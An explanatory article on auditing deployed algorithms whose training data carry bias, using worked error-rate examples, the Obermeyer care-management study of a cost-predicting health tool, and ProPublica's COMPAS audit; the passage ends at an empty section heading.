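# Auditing deployed algorithms when bias in the training data cannot be removed

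## What an audit tests, and why biased data can mislead it

An algorithm audit is a structured test of an algorithm, and of the way people use it, against stated criteria. Many audited algorithms sort people. Hospitals use them to pick patients for extra care, tax authorities to pick returns to examine, and employers to pick applicants to interview. Most are statistical models trained on past records. In training, a developer adjusts the model to predict a recorded outcome, called the label, from other facts about each person. The model then scores each new person, and the system flags everyone who scores above a set threshold.

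A model trained on records that reflect past discrimination, or that omit some people or their outcomes, tends to reproduce those flaws. Often nobody has clean data to use instead. An audit can still show where such a model fails, but the same flawed records can also mislead the auditor.

### Who audits, and when

Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, distinguish auditors by their relationship to the organisation they audit. Internal auditors work for it, external auditors are independent but under contract to it, and third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists or academics, have no contract with it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) instead calls all outside auditors external.

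An auditor's tie to the organisation being audited usually determines how much the auditor can see. Internal teams can inspect the training data and the model's workings, as Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy set out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). Researchers and civil-society groups mostly have black-box access, which means they can only feed in inputs and observe outputs. Black-box tests don't require access to trade secrets, and they show how the system behaves, but they reveal little about why it fails. Cen and Alur also acknowledge the criticism that these tests cannot suggest a remedy.

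Audits are less often independent than the word implies. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed audits of whole AI systems and found that most had no external, independent auditor and that evaluation criteria varied significantly between them. By aviation's standards, these were closer to evaluations than to formal audits. They still count as audits under a definition that includes self-tests, and a self-test may be the only test with full access to the data.

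Before release, developers normally train the model on part of the historical data and test it on the rest. An audit of a deployed system tests it in use, with live inputs, staff who follow or ignore its flags, and a population that may have changed since the records ended. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US standards institute NIST, give three reasons to keep measuring after release: to confirm that the system works as expected in real conditions, to catch unforeseen outputs and drift, and to find unexpected consequences of using it in new settings. When a problem is found late, harm can spread while the organisation works on a remedy. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that the remedy has to come fast, which rules out retraining the whole model.

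Neither kind of test avoids the problem of biased data by itself. The held-back data come from the same records as the training data and have the same defects. Data from live use are newer, but the system's own decisions have shaped them.

### Defects that stay in the data

A model trained on accurate data can still predict the wrong outcome if its label is a proxy, meaning a recorded outcome that stands in for an unrecorded one. For example, a US care-management algorithm predicted patients' costs instead of their need for care. Changing the label helps only if someone recorded a better one.

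Label bias is error in the label that differs between groups. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from label noise, the generic disagreement between recorded and correct labels. Earlier research cited in the paper found that models are robust to label noise but sensitive to label bias even at modest scales. This is plausible because random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, while a model learns errors that all point the same way for one group as if they were facts about that group. If caseworkers recorded one group's problems less fully ten years ago, the missing entries cannot be recovered.

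With selective labels, the outcome is known only for people whom an earlier decision selected. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. Cleaning the data cannot supply these missing outcomes, because they never happened. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) examines two workarounds. The auditor can compare groups among accepted people alone, which the paper calls naive, or fill in the missing outcomes with a second model, whose errors then distort the comparison.

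A coverage gap means too few training examples, or none, of some group or type of case. Organisations have managed to repair this defect more often than any of the others. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), an account of fairness testing at Facebook, describes how researchers at Jigsaw noticed their toxic-comment classifier flagging innocuous comments that contained words such as "gay" or "muslim". They added neutral phrases with those words to the training data, and the system improved. But scans of a rare injury are harder to obtain than neutral phrases, and some groups are too small to supply many examples of anything.

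Conditions also change between training and use. Populations shift, applicants and staff adapt to the system, and organisations use it for new purposes. Data on next year's applicants do not exist when the developer trains the model, so the only safeguard is to test it again later.

Even where better data could exist, the organisation may have no right to it. An auditor needs to know who belongs to which group to compare them, but most institutions that run audits have incomplete demographic data, according to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025). They never collected it, or people declined to give it, or the records are inconsistent. Sometimes the law restricts collection. The FDIC's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* guidance explains that a US lender may not ask about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex, with certain exceptions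 such as a self-test.

The European Union's AI Act at first let only the providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias. An amendment of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extended the permission to organisations that use such systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. The conditions remain strict. Under *Article 4a*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, an organisation may process sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must not give other parties access to the sensitive data, and must delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period has ended. The bar on access could make outside audits difficult. The paragraph that extends the permission also states that it creates no obligation to look for bias.

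An organisation that bought its algorithm may never have had the training data. Vadlamani and colleagues describe AI companies becoming more restrictive about data and model design as competition grows. A hospital or city council in that position cannot clean records that a vendor holds, but it can still test how the product affects its own patients or residents.

### Counting errors

Suppose a social service uses a model to find people in need of support. It runs the model on 1,000 people, 200 of whom are in need, with this result:

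| | In need | Not in need | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 700 | 750 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the group for whom the outcome is true, here 200 of 1,000, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of people not in need who are wrongly flagged, here 100 of 800, or 12.5%. The false negative rate is the share of people in need who are missed, here 50 of 200, or 25%. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who are not in need, here 100 of 250, or 40%.

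The same 100 mistaken flags yield 12.5% or 40%, depending on the denominator. The choice of denominator matters when groups differ in how many easy cases they contain. Bakalar and colleagues give the example of a filter for online harassment. A group whose members post many birthday greetings will have a low false positive rate, because every greeting counts towards the denominator and none was at risk of removal. In the table, adding 1,000 people who obviously need no support would cut the false positive rate from 12.5% to 5.6% without changing the treatment of anybody already there.

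A score is calibrated between groups if people with the same score have the outcome equally often in each group. If 30% of people who score 0.3 in one group turn out to be in need, but 45% do in another, the score understates need in the second group. When the outcome is more common in one group than another, a model usually cannot have both calibrated scores and equal error rates. This conflict became prominent in debates over criminal risk scores.

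All the error rates, and calibration too, depend on knowing who is in need. Bakalar and colleagues observe that popular fairness measures rely on the recorded labels being correct, and that researchers often acknowledge the labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias.

### How the wrong model passes

Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 1,000 people, 200 of them in need. The records show all 200 in group A but only 100 in group B, perhaps because people in B had less contact with the service. One model copies the records and flags 200 people in A and 100 in B. A better model flags exactly the 200 people in need in each group. The table gives both models' error rates, first against the records and then against true need.

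| Model | Checked against | False negative rate, A | False negative rate, B | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the records | Records | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Copies the records | True need | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Finds everyone in need | Records | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Finds everyone in need | True need | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An auditor who has only the records gives the copying model a perfect result, even though it misses half the people in need in group B. The same auditor fails the model that misses nobody. In group B, 100 of that model's 200 flags fall on people whom the records show as not in need, so its apparent false positive rate is 100 out of 900, or 11%, against zero in A. Its apparent false discovery rate is 50% in B and zero in A, so it fails the calibration test as well.

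The failed audit could also lead the organisation to make a harmful change. To close the apparent gap, it might raise the threshold for group B or retrain the model to fit the records more closely, and either change would exclude people whom the records had already missed. A larger sample would not correct the audit, because even with a million people in each group the percentages would be the same, and the auditor would be more confident in them.

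One comparison does not need the labels. An auditor can see from the flags alone that the copying model selects 20% of group A and 10% of group B. The impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, is 0.5, well under the 0.8 that US guidance treats as a warning sign. The organisation can reply that, according to its records, group B has half as much need. That reply would be right if the records were accurate, but the impact ratio cannot show whether they are.

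Biased test data has misled real audits. Mishra and Gorana (2021), in *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, recorded 112 students in India and tested commercial speech recognition from Amazon, Google and Microsoft against transcripts by hired freelancers. The software did markedly worse for rural speakers when compared with the original transcripts. The urban transcribers had tidied up the grammar against their instructions, and rural speech contained more to tidy, so software that got the words right was scored as wrong. After the researchers corrected the transcripts in two further rounds, the rural–urban gap disappeared.

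In medical imaging, this effect is called the biased ruler. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, used breast scans that came with two outlines of each tumour, one by expert radiologists and one by software. They measured how closely a model's outlines matched each version on the Dice scale, where 1 is perfect overlap. The gap between the best-served and worst-served age groups was 0.0399 against the experts' outlines and 0.0559 against the software's, so measuring against the software's outlines overstated younger patients' real disadvantage by 40%. When the researchers trained a model on the software's outlines instead, the true gap grew to 0.0661.

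### Reference evidence

An auditor can avoid relying on the biased record by checking the algorithm against reference evidence, which is data from outside that record and need not cover everyone. In the two-group example, caseworkers could visit a random 90 of the 900 people in group B whom the copying model left unflagged. They should find about ten in need, but none among 80 of the 800 unflagged people in group A. This difference would expose the failure that the records concealed. At Facebook, Bakalar and colleagues had experts in the written policy judge a subset of posts again, then used those judgements to check the ordinary reviewers whose decisions train the models.

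Evidence from another source is not automatically independent of the model. *False Confidence* (2026) scored one set of predictions, outlines of bones in the neck, against expert labels and then against another model's output. None of 63 tests for group differences was significant with the expert labels, but 11 were with the model's output. Both models had learned partly from the same expert labels, so they resembled each other more than either resembled the truth. This removed the ordinary scatter in the scores and made trivial differences statistically significant. One flagged age gap was 0.6 points out of 100, with every group above 97. The breast-scan reference had exaggerated a gap, this one shrank the gap and made it look certain, and the Indian transcripts showed a gap where none existed. Because these errors vary so much, an auditor cannot correct for them with a standard adjustment.

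Good reference evidence is expensive because it usually means paying skilled people to look at cases one by one. Statistical methods can reduce how much of it an audit needs. In *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, Gao and Gronsbell (2025) combine a small labelled set, which must be labelled correctly, with a large unlabelled one by predicting the missing outcomes. In two audits on health data, this cut the variance of the estimates by about half, roughly what doubling the labelled sample would do.

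Sometimes no such evidence exists, and the auditor must state what they used instead. The 2026 framework by Parikh and colleagues checks for label bias without clean labels. It finds where the model confidently disagrees with the recorded labels in the training data, then compares how often this happens in each group. Parikh and colleagues call the results proxy estimates because a systematic error in the model would produce the same pattern. On one set of skin-lesion images with a single outline per image, they do not attribute the disparities to label error alone.

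A simpler option is sensitivity analysis, which recomputes a finding under a range of assumptions about the bias. The copying model's false negative rate in group B depends on how many people in need the records omit from that group. If they omit nobody, the rate is zero, and an auditor who publishes only that figure is assuming that the records are complete. If they omit 50 people, the rate is 50 out of 150, or 33%, and if they omit 100, it is 50%.

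## A US care-management algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published in *Science* in October 2019 by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, is the best-known audit of a proxy label. It used a hospital's existing records to check a commercial tool that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because the tool predicted how much patients would cost, not how ill they would be. The paper does not name the tool, but GovTech identified it as Impact Pro, and Healthcare Finance News printed a statement from its vendor, Optum.

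### How scores led to extra care

Health systems use the tool for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses, extra primary-care appointments and better-coordinated treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems want to reserve them for the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to predict because it is the difference between how a patient would fare with the programme and without it. Developers try to predict need instead, assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

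The algorithm took in a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. It did not use race. It was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the current year. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for enrolment. For patients above the 55th percentile, the primary-care doctor received background information and a prompt to consider enrolling them.

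The researchers obtained data from 2013 to 2015 on all the hospital's primary-care patients under risk-based contracts, which make doctors and hospitals bear some of the financial risk of care. The main sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, based on self-reported race, and covered about 100,000 patient-years. All the patients had insurance. The researchers counted anyone who identified as Black as Black, so they could not report separate findings for people of more than one race or ethnicity.

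Unlike most outside auditors, Obermeyer and colleagues could see the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, and what later happened to the patients. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they finished the analysis.

### Same score, different health

The audit's main test was a calibration test that used patients' health as the outcome, where an ordinary one would have used cost, the algorithm's own label. The researchers grouped patients by score and, within each group, compared the average health of Black and white patients in the year that the score was meant to predict. If the score measures need, the averages should match: E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white], where R is the score, H is health and E is the average.

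"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" first measured health by counting each patient's active chronic conditions, using diagnoses in the hospital's electronic records. At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26%.

A count of diagnoses does not show how severe each illness is, so the researchers repeated the comparison with blood pressure and with blood tests for diabetes, kidney failure, cholesterol and anaemia. Black patients were again less healthy at the same score. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over several months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. From earlier trials and long-term studies, the researchers calculated that gaps of this size imply differences in mortality of 7.6%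 and 30% respectively. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for organisations that use such tools, states more cautiously that Black patients were sicker on most lab values and at most score percentiles.

The programme itself could have distorted the comparison if enrolment made high scorers healthier than they would otherwise have been. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect of this kind.

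### Why the tool looked sound on cost

When the researchers ran the same comparison on cost, the disparity almost vanished.

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Yearly cost, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Yearly cost, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

The tool predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, so an auditor who checked its scores only against recorded cost would have passed it. But equally sick patients in the two groups had different costs. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical costs per year than White patients. The gap was still $1,144 when the researchers held the specific illnesses constant. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and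 dialysis.

Obermeyer and colleagues could not determine from their data why spending differed. They point to earlier research on transport, on jobs and child care that compete with appointments, on distrust of the health system, and on doctors' perceptions of Black patients. In one trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts spending accurately will reproduce the difference, even if race is not one of its inputs.

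Selection rates would have misled an auditor too. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those scoring above the 97th percentile, so the tool selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. The impact ratio is roughly 0.63, which makes white patients appear disadvantaged. But Black patients in the sample were sicker, averaging 1.9 active conditions against 1.2 for white patients, and on that evidence the tool should have selected them even more often. Equalising the selection rates would have cut their share of places from 17.7% to 11.9%.

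*Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from lung-cancer screening. In the paper's data, 74% of Black people and 62% of white people had an estimated risk above the recommended screening threshold of 2%. Screening 62% of each group would raise the threshold for Black people to about 2.6% and leave out some who would be expected to benefit.

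### The simulated rise from 17.7% to 46.5%

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated selection without the disparity to show how it affected who got a place. They compared the white patient just above the threshold with the Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

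This figure measures the size of the problem, but no hospital could achieve it by installing a new model, because the swaps rely on how ill patients actually were during the year, which nobody knows when the scores are produced. Later accounts have missed this distinction. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026), for example, attributes the whole rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the rise was much smaller when the researchers made that replacement.

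### Changing the label

The researchers trained three models of their own on two thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. The models differed only in the label: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. None used race. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. The middle columns give these patients' share of all costs and conditions in the test data.

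| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of selected patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models perform about equally well on ordinary measures. Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost lowers the share of costs captured by 4.4 percentage points and raises the share of illness captured by 4.3 points, while the share of avoidable costs captured hardly changes. Yet the Black share of the selected patients nearly doubles. A developer who compared only predictive accuracy could have picked any of the three labels without noticing how much the choice affected who received care.

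Doctors did little to correct the commercial tool's ranking. Of the patients enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each score percentile, at the same rates, the figure would have been 18.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference in the study's test (P = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each percentile would have given 26.9%. These simulations leave out some practical limits on enrolment, so they may overstate what doctors could have done. Still, the human decisions in this programme came after the score and mostly followed it, which bears on a common defence of such tools, that human decision-makers are badly biased too and people go on relying on them. The computer scientist Rayid Ghani, who may well be right, raised this objection in a news report that the AI Incident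 Database reproduces.

After completing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The two teams then kept the same patients, inputs and training process but changed the label to an index that combined health with cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%. This is strong evidence that the fault lay in the label, although the 84% figure somewhat overstates the improvement, because the researchers measured it in chronic conditions and the new label was partly a prediction of health. Blood tests would have been a more independent check.

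This repair changed which column the model predicted and did not correct any past records. The spending data stayed distorted, and the manufacturer couldn't have fixed them, since no one can work out what a patient would have spent with better access to care. But the files also contained diagnoses, and the algorithm already used diagnosis codes as inputs.

Changing the label worked because a better one existed for the same patients and in sufficient numbers. For criminal risk scores, no unbiased outcome is on record. A new label also would not help a system that already estimates the right quantity but does so poorly for some groups. The *Playbook* gives the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin. They performed poorly on Black patients, probably because their developers had relied mainly on data from white patients, so they need better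 data.

### The four steps of the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*

The 2021 guide turns the study into a procedure that organisations can apply to their own systems. They list the algorithms they use, screen them for bias, retrain or abandon those that fail, and set up structures to prevent a recurrence.

The inventory covers any quantitative information that helps someone make a decision, including simple point scores that staff may not think of as algorithms. The *Playbook* suggests asking staff open-ended questions and searching the records system for words such as "score" and "risk", and it recommends making a senior executive responsible for the list. In this case the inventory would include the tool that the population-health team calls a "risk engine".

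The first step in screening is to identify what the algorithm ought to predict (its ideal target) and what it does predict (its actual target). The ideal target depends on the decision that the score informs, and here it is a need for care that extra help could address. The actual target may be hard to find out. In the *Playbook*'s version of this case, the team leader says that the tool predicts "risk", and only the developer's promotional material shows that it predicts medical spending over the next year.

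The organisation then draws a graph with the score along the bottom and the ideal target up the side, with a separate line for each group. If the lines diverge, patients from different groups with the same score have different needs. Because no single variable captures health, the guide recommends redrawing the graph with several measures, as the 2019 study did with blood tests. Automatic accuracy checks cannot replace this step because they compare the score with the actual target, not the ideal one.

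The right measure of failure also depends on the decision. Giving one patient a place in a care programme denies it to another, so the *Playbook* puts accuracy across the whole range of scores first. In an emergency department, an initial assessment takes little time, while a missed critical condition may be fatal. When a hospital wanted to check its triage score, the *Playbook* team asked emergency doctors and nurses to list the conditions they would least want to miss. The existing score caught those conditions much better in white patients than in Black patients.

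The *Playbook*'s third recommended step is to retrain the model on the variables that exposed the bias, then redraw the graph with the new scores. In the care-management data, retraining produced the change from 14% to 27%. A hospital that buys its scores from a vendor may be unable to retrain the model. It can look for other data, collect its own, or stop using the tool, and by then it at least knows what to require of a replacement.

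Prevention depends mostly on documentation and responsibility. For each algorithm, the organisation records what it should predict, what it actually predicts, the population it was trained on and how well it performs for disadvantaged groups. Staff have a safe way to report concerns, and a permanent team repeats the audit regularly and whenever the data or uses change. If the hospital had kept such a record, it would have listed "health needs" beside "total cost" for this tool, and staff could have seen the mismatch before anyone ran a test.

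### Diagnoses depend on access too

The number of chronic conditions is a better label than cost, but it is still a proxy. A patient has to see a doctor to be diagnosed, and the barriers that reduce Black patients' spending can also leave their illnesses unrecorded. The *Playbook* acknowledges this and adds that even blood pressure is known only for patients who come in for care. It also notes that the chance of a disease being coded varies with the doctor, the hospital's billing practices and the patient's insurance.

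Suppose the hospital's records missed one in ten of Black patients' chronic conditions and none of white patients'. The true averages at the 97th percentile would then be about 5.3 for Black patients and 3.8 for white patients, a gap of 1.5 conditions instead of 1.0. The finding that the tool was biased would stand, because this kind of under-recording makes the bias look smaller than it is. But the repaired model would still select too few of the patients whose illnesses go unrecorded, because it would learn to treat them as healthy.

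Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus proposed a way to handle such gaps in a 2020 *Nature* comment, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in their course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. They argue that if nobody has measured access to care, a developer who wants to predict need should set out how access might depend on ethnicity and affect costs. The developer can then run a sensitivity analysis on those assumptions, although the analysis cannot show which patients are missing from the records.

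One health organisation in the *Playbook* wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with poorly controlled diabetes, including those who had not been tested. The usual method trains a model on all patients to predict a high HbA1c result, which in effect treats everyone without a test as healthy. The organisation instead trained its model only on patients who had taken the test, then applied it to those who hadn't. It planned to send home testing kits to the untested patients with the highest predicted risk. In preliminary results, the people the model identified were disproportionately patients of colour and residents of poorer neighbourhoods. The prediction still assumes that untested patients resemble tested ones with similar records, but the organisation can use the kit results to check that assumption.

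Relabelling may also work better at the top of the ranking than lower down. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) compared the same kinds of label using AEq, a metric based on how readily a model can learn each group's data. Black and white patients with high predicted cost differed by 0.47 on this metric. When predicted chronic conditions replaced cost as the measure of risk, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But among lower-risk patients, significant racial differences remained with either label. These remaining differences matter for a programme like this one, which asked doctors to consider patients from the 55th percentile upwards.

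### Was cost the wrong target?

A hospital could reply that it wanted to predict cost. Obermeyer and colleagues concede that the manufacturer's choice was reasonable, since care-management programmes aim partly to save money and the most expensive patients might offer the largest savings. Predicting cost was also standard practice. In 2016, the Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten of the most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

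The researchers argue that the programmes don't reduce every kind of cost. They work mainly by preventing patients from suddenly getting worse and needing hospital care, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. If so, avoidable cost or illness is a better guide to who should get a place, even for a hospital that cares about its budget. But neither label measures benefit directly. A patient with six chronic conditions may gain less from a nurse's attention than one with three, and the study's data aren't enough to tell whether this is true.

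Ragnedda and Ruiu take the disagreement as a reason to start audits earlier. They argue that an audit that begins after an institution has chosen its objective may certify an unequal policy. They want auditors to record who chose the objective, which alternatives the institution considered, and why each proxy represents the underlying goal. The *Playbook* covers part of this by comparing ideal and actual targets, but it lets the organisation define its own ideal. If a hospital openly said it wanted to find its most expensive patients, the two targets would match and the tool would pass. The objection would then be to the hospital's policy, which retraining the algorithm would not change.

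### Keeping cost as the label

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that a developer who has no better label can still reduce the damage by leaving out some inputs. If two patients have the same diagnoses but one had higher medical bills last year, that patient will probably have higher bills next year too, so past spending improves a forecast of cost. But if the bills were higher because that patient had easier access to care, the difference has little bearing on who is sicker, and a model that uses it will rank that patient too high.

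The paper gives a formal condition under which dropping an input with a linear effect improves a model's predictions of the true outcome, even though it worsens predictions of the proxy. The condition holds if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, the input rises with the proxy but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse, or is unrelated to the true outcome.

This was tested on the synthetic dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of confidential patient records. Two models were trained to predict cost, one using all 150 available inputs and the other using 128, without past spending or demographic details. The models were compared on how many patients they found who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of these high-need patients and enrolled more Black patients. The *Playbook*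 had advised organisations to concentrate on the target instead of the inputs, because a model with a biased target will be biased whatever inputs it uses. The smaller model may well be biased too, but the choice of inputs evidently affects how biased a model is.

At least one vendor, the actuarial firm Milliman, had already made a similar choice. Milliman (2020) reported that its MARA risk models leave out prior cost so that heavy use of services due to poor care does not inflate a patient's score. The firm tested the models for racial bias with metrics like those in the 2019 study.

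It is unclear how many health systems still rank patients by predicted cost, or whether the manufacturer ever released the improved label. Researchers still build cost models and audit them against cost. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* (2024) developed models for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. To look for bias in the cost predictions, the study compared predicted with observed costs for each racial and ethnic group. It also tested whether removing race from the inputs would make the models underestimate risk for minorities, and separately compared error rates for predicted hospital and emergency visits. These checks suit a model meant to forecast spending or visits. But if a health plan used the cost predictions to decide who needs care, comparing predicted with observed costs would miss the failure found in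 2019, because the tool studied then passed the same test.

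## Criminal risk scores, where no unbiased outcome exists

The hospital in the care-management study had diagnoses and blood tests for the same patients whose costs had biased the tool. Courts have no comparable data for criminal risk scores. These scores estimate how likely a defendant is to commit a new offence, but the records cover only new arrests. Many offenders are never caught, and the chance of being caught depends partly on how the police operate.

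The best-known of these tools is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), from the US company Northpointe, now called Equivant. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a questionnaire when they enter jail, and the software turns their answers into scores from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The county uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

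### ProPublica's audit

In May 2016 the US news organisation ProPublica published an audit of COMPAS and concluded that it was biased against Black defendants. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the journalists used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people to court and jail records by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

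The journalists counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluding traffic tickets and missed court dates. They followed Northpointe's own guide, which describes the score as predicting a new misdemeanour or felony within two years. They counted defendants with medium or high scores as flagged. The table gives the results for Black and white defendants, computed from ProPublica's published counts. Precision is the share of flagged people who had a new arrest.

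| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Flagged as medium or high risk | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. Among those who were rearrested, it gave low scores to white defendants far more often than to Black defendants.

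ProPublica's data contained a mistake that went unnoticed for three years. Among people with less than two years of records, ProPublica dropped those without a new arrest but kept those who had been rearrested. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, calculated that this raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The base rates and precision in the table are therefore too high. Correcting the mistake hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, because each is a percentage of people with the same outcome, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

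### Why both sides could be right

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong test. A COMPAS flag was about equally reliable for both groups, as the last row of the table shows. Other critics found that the scores were also calibrated between the two groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed both points on ProPublica's data, though calibration held only approximately. ProPublica answered that equal reliability might satisfy the judges who use the scores, but that a defendant wrongly classified as a future criminal would see things very differently.

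Chouldechova showed that the two findings are connected. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV the precision (short for positive predictive value), FNR the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. In a group of N people, pN have a new arrest, and the tool correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people without a new arrest gives the false positive rate:

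FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly. COMPAS is far from that standard, since it classified only about 65% of the defendants correctly.

Suppose a tool has a precision of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people are rearrested. The tool correctly flags 300 of them and wrongly flags 200 of the 500 who are not rearrested, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, 400 people are rearrested. The tool correctly flags 240 of them and wrongly flags 160 of the 600 who are not, a false positive rate of 27%. Although nobody has treated the groups differently, a person who is not rearrested is 1.5 times as likely to be flagged in the first group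 as in the second.

A developer can choose which measure to leave unequal. Chouldechova calculated that making COMPAS's false positive rates equal without changing its precision would require the false negative rate for Black defendants to rise from 28% to about 70%. She suggested that it may sometimes be better to give up equal precision, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group. Amsterdam also had to choose which measure to leave unequal when it built a model to detect welfare fraud.

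Which errors matter most depends on what happens to the people flagged. Suppose flagged defendants get the longest permitted sentence and everyone else gets the shortest. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between two groups is then the gap in their false positive rates times the difference between the longest and shortest sentences. COMPAS's false positive rate is 21 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones, so if the two sentences differ by 12 months, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average. If a high score led to extra support instead of a penalty, false negatives would matter more, because they would deprive people of help.

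### Arrests as the measure of truth

Both sides of this dispute measured reoffending by new arrests, so p in the formula is a rate of arrest. Chouldechova acknowledged this problem and cited FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Many people in the data with no new arrest may therefore have reoffended. If police catch one group's offenders more often than another's, every rate in ProPublica's table could be misleading.

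Drug offences provide the clearest evidence that arrests misrepresent racial differences in offending. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) cite national figures in which Black people make up 29% of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of people who use illegal drugs. They argue that reliable figures exist only for who gets arrested, not for who commits crimes, and that the difference in base rates should not be treated as a fact about behaviour.

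The bias also affects the inputs. Many risk scores use prior arrests, which undercount the past offences of people whom police seldom catch. Auditors often adjust for criminal history, and this can therefore hide part of the bias. In Chouldechova's analysis of people with no new arrest, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the current charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high.

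Nobody can find out which defendants in a random sample committed undetected offences, whereas a tax authority can audit a random sample of returns to learn what its usual selection misses.

### How hidden offending would change the result

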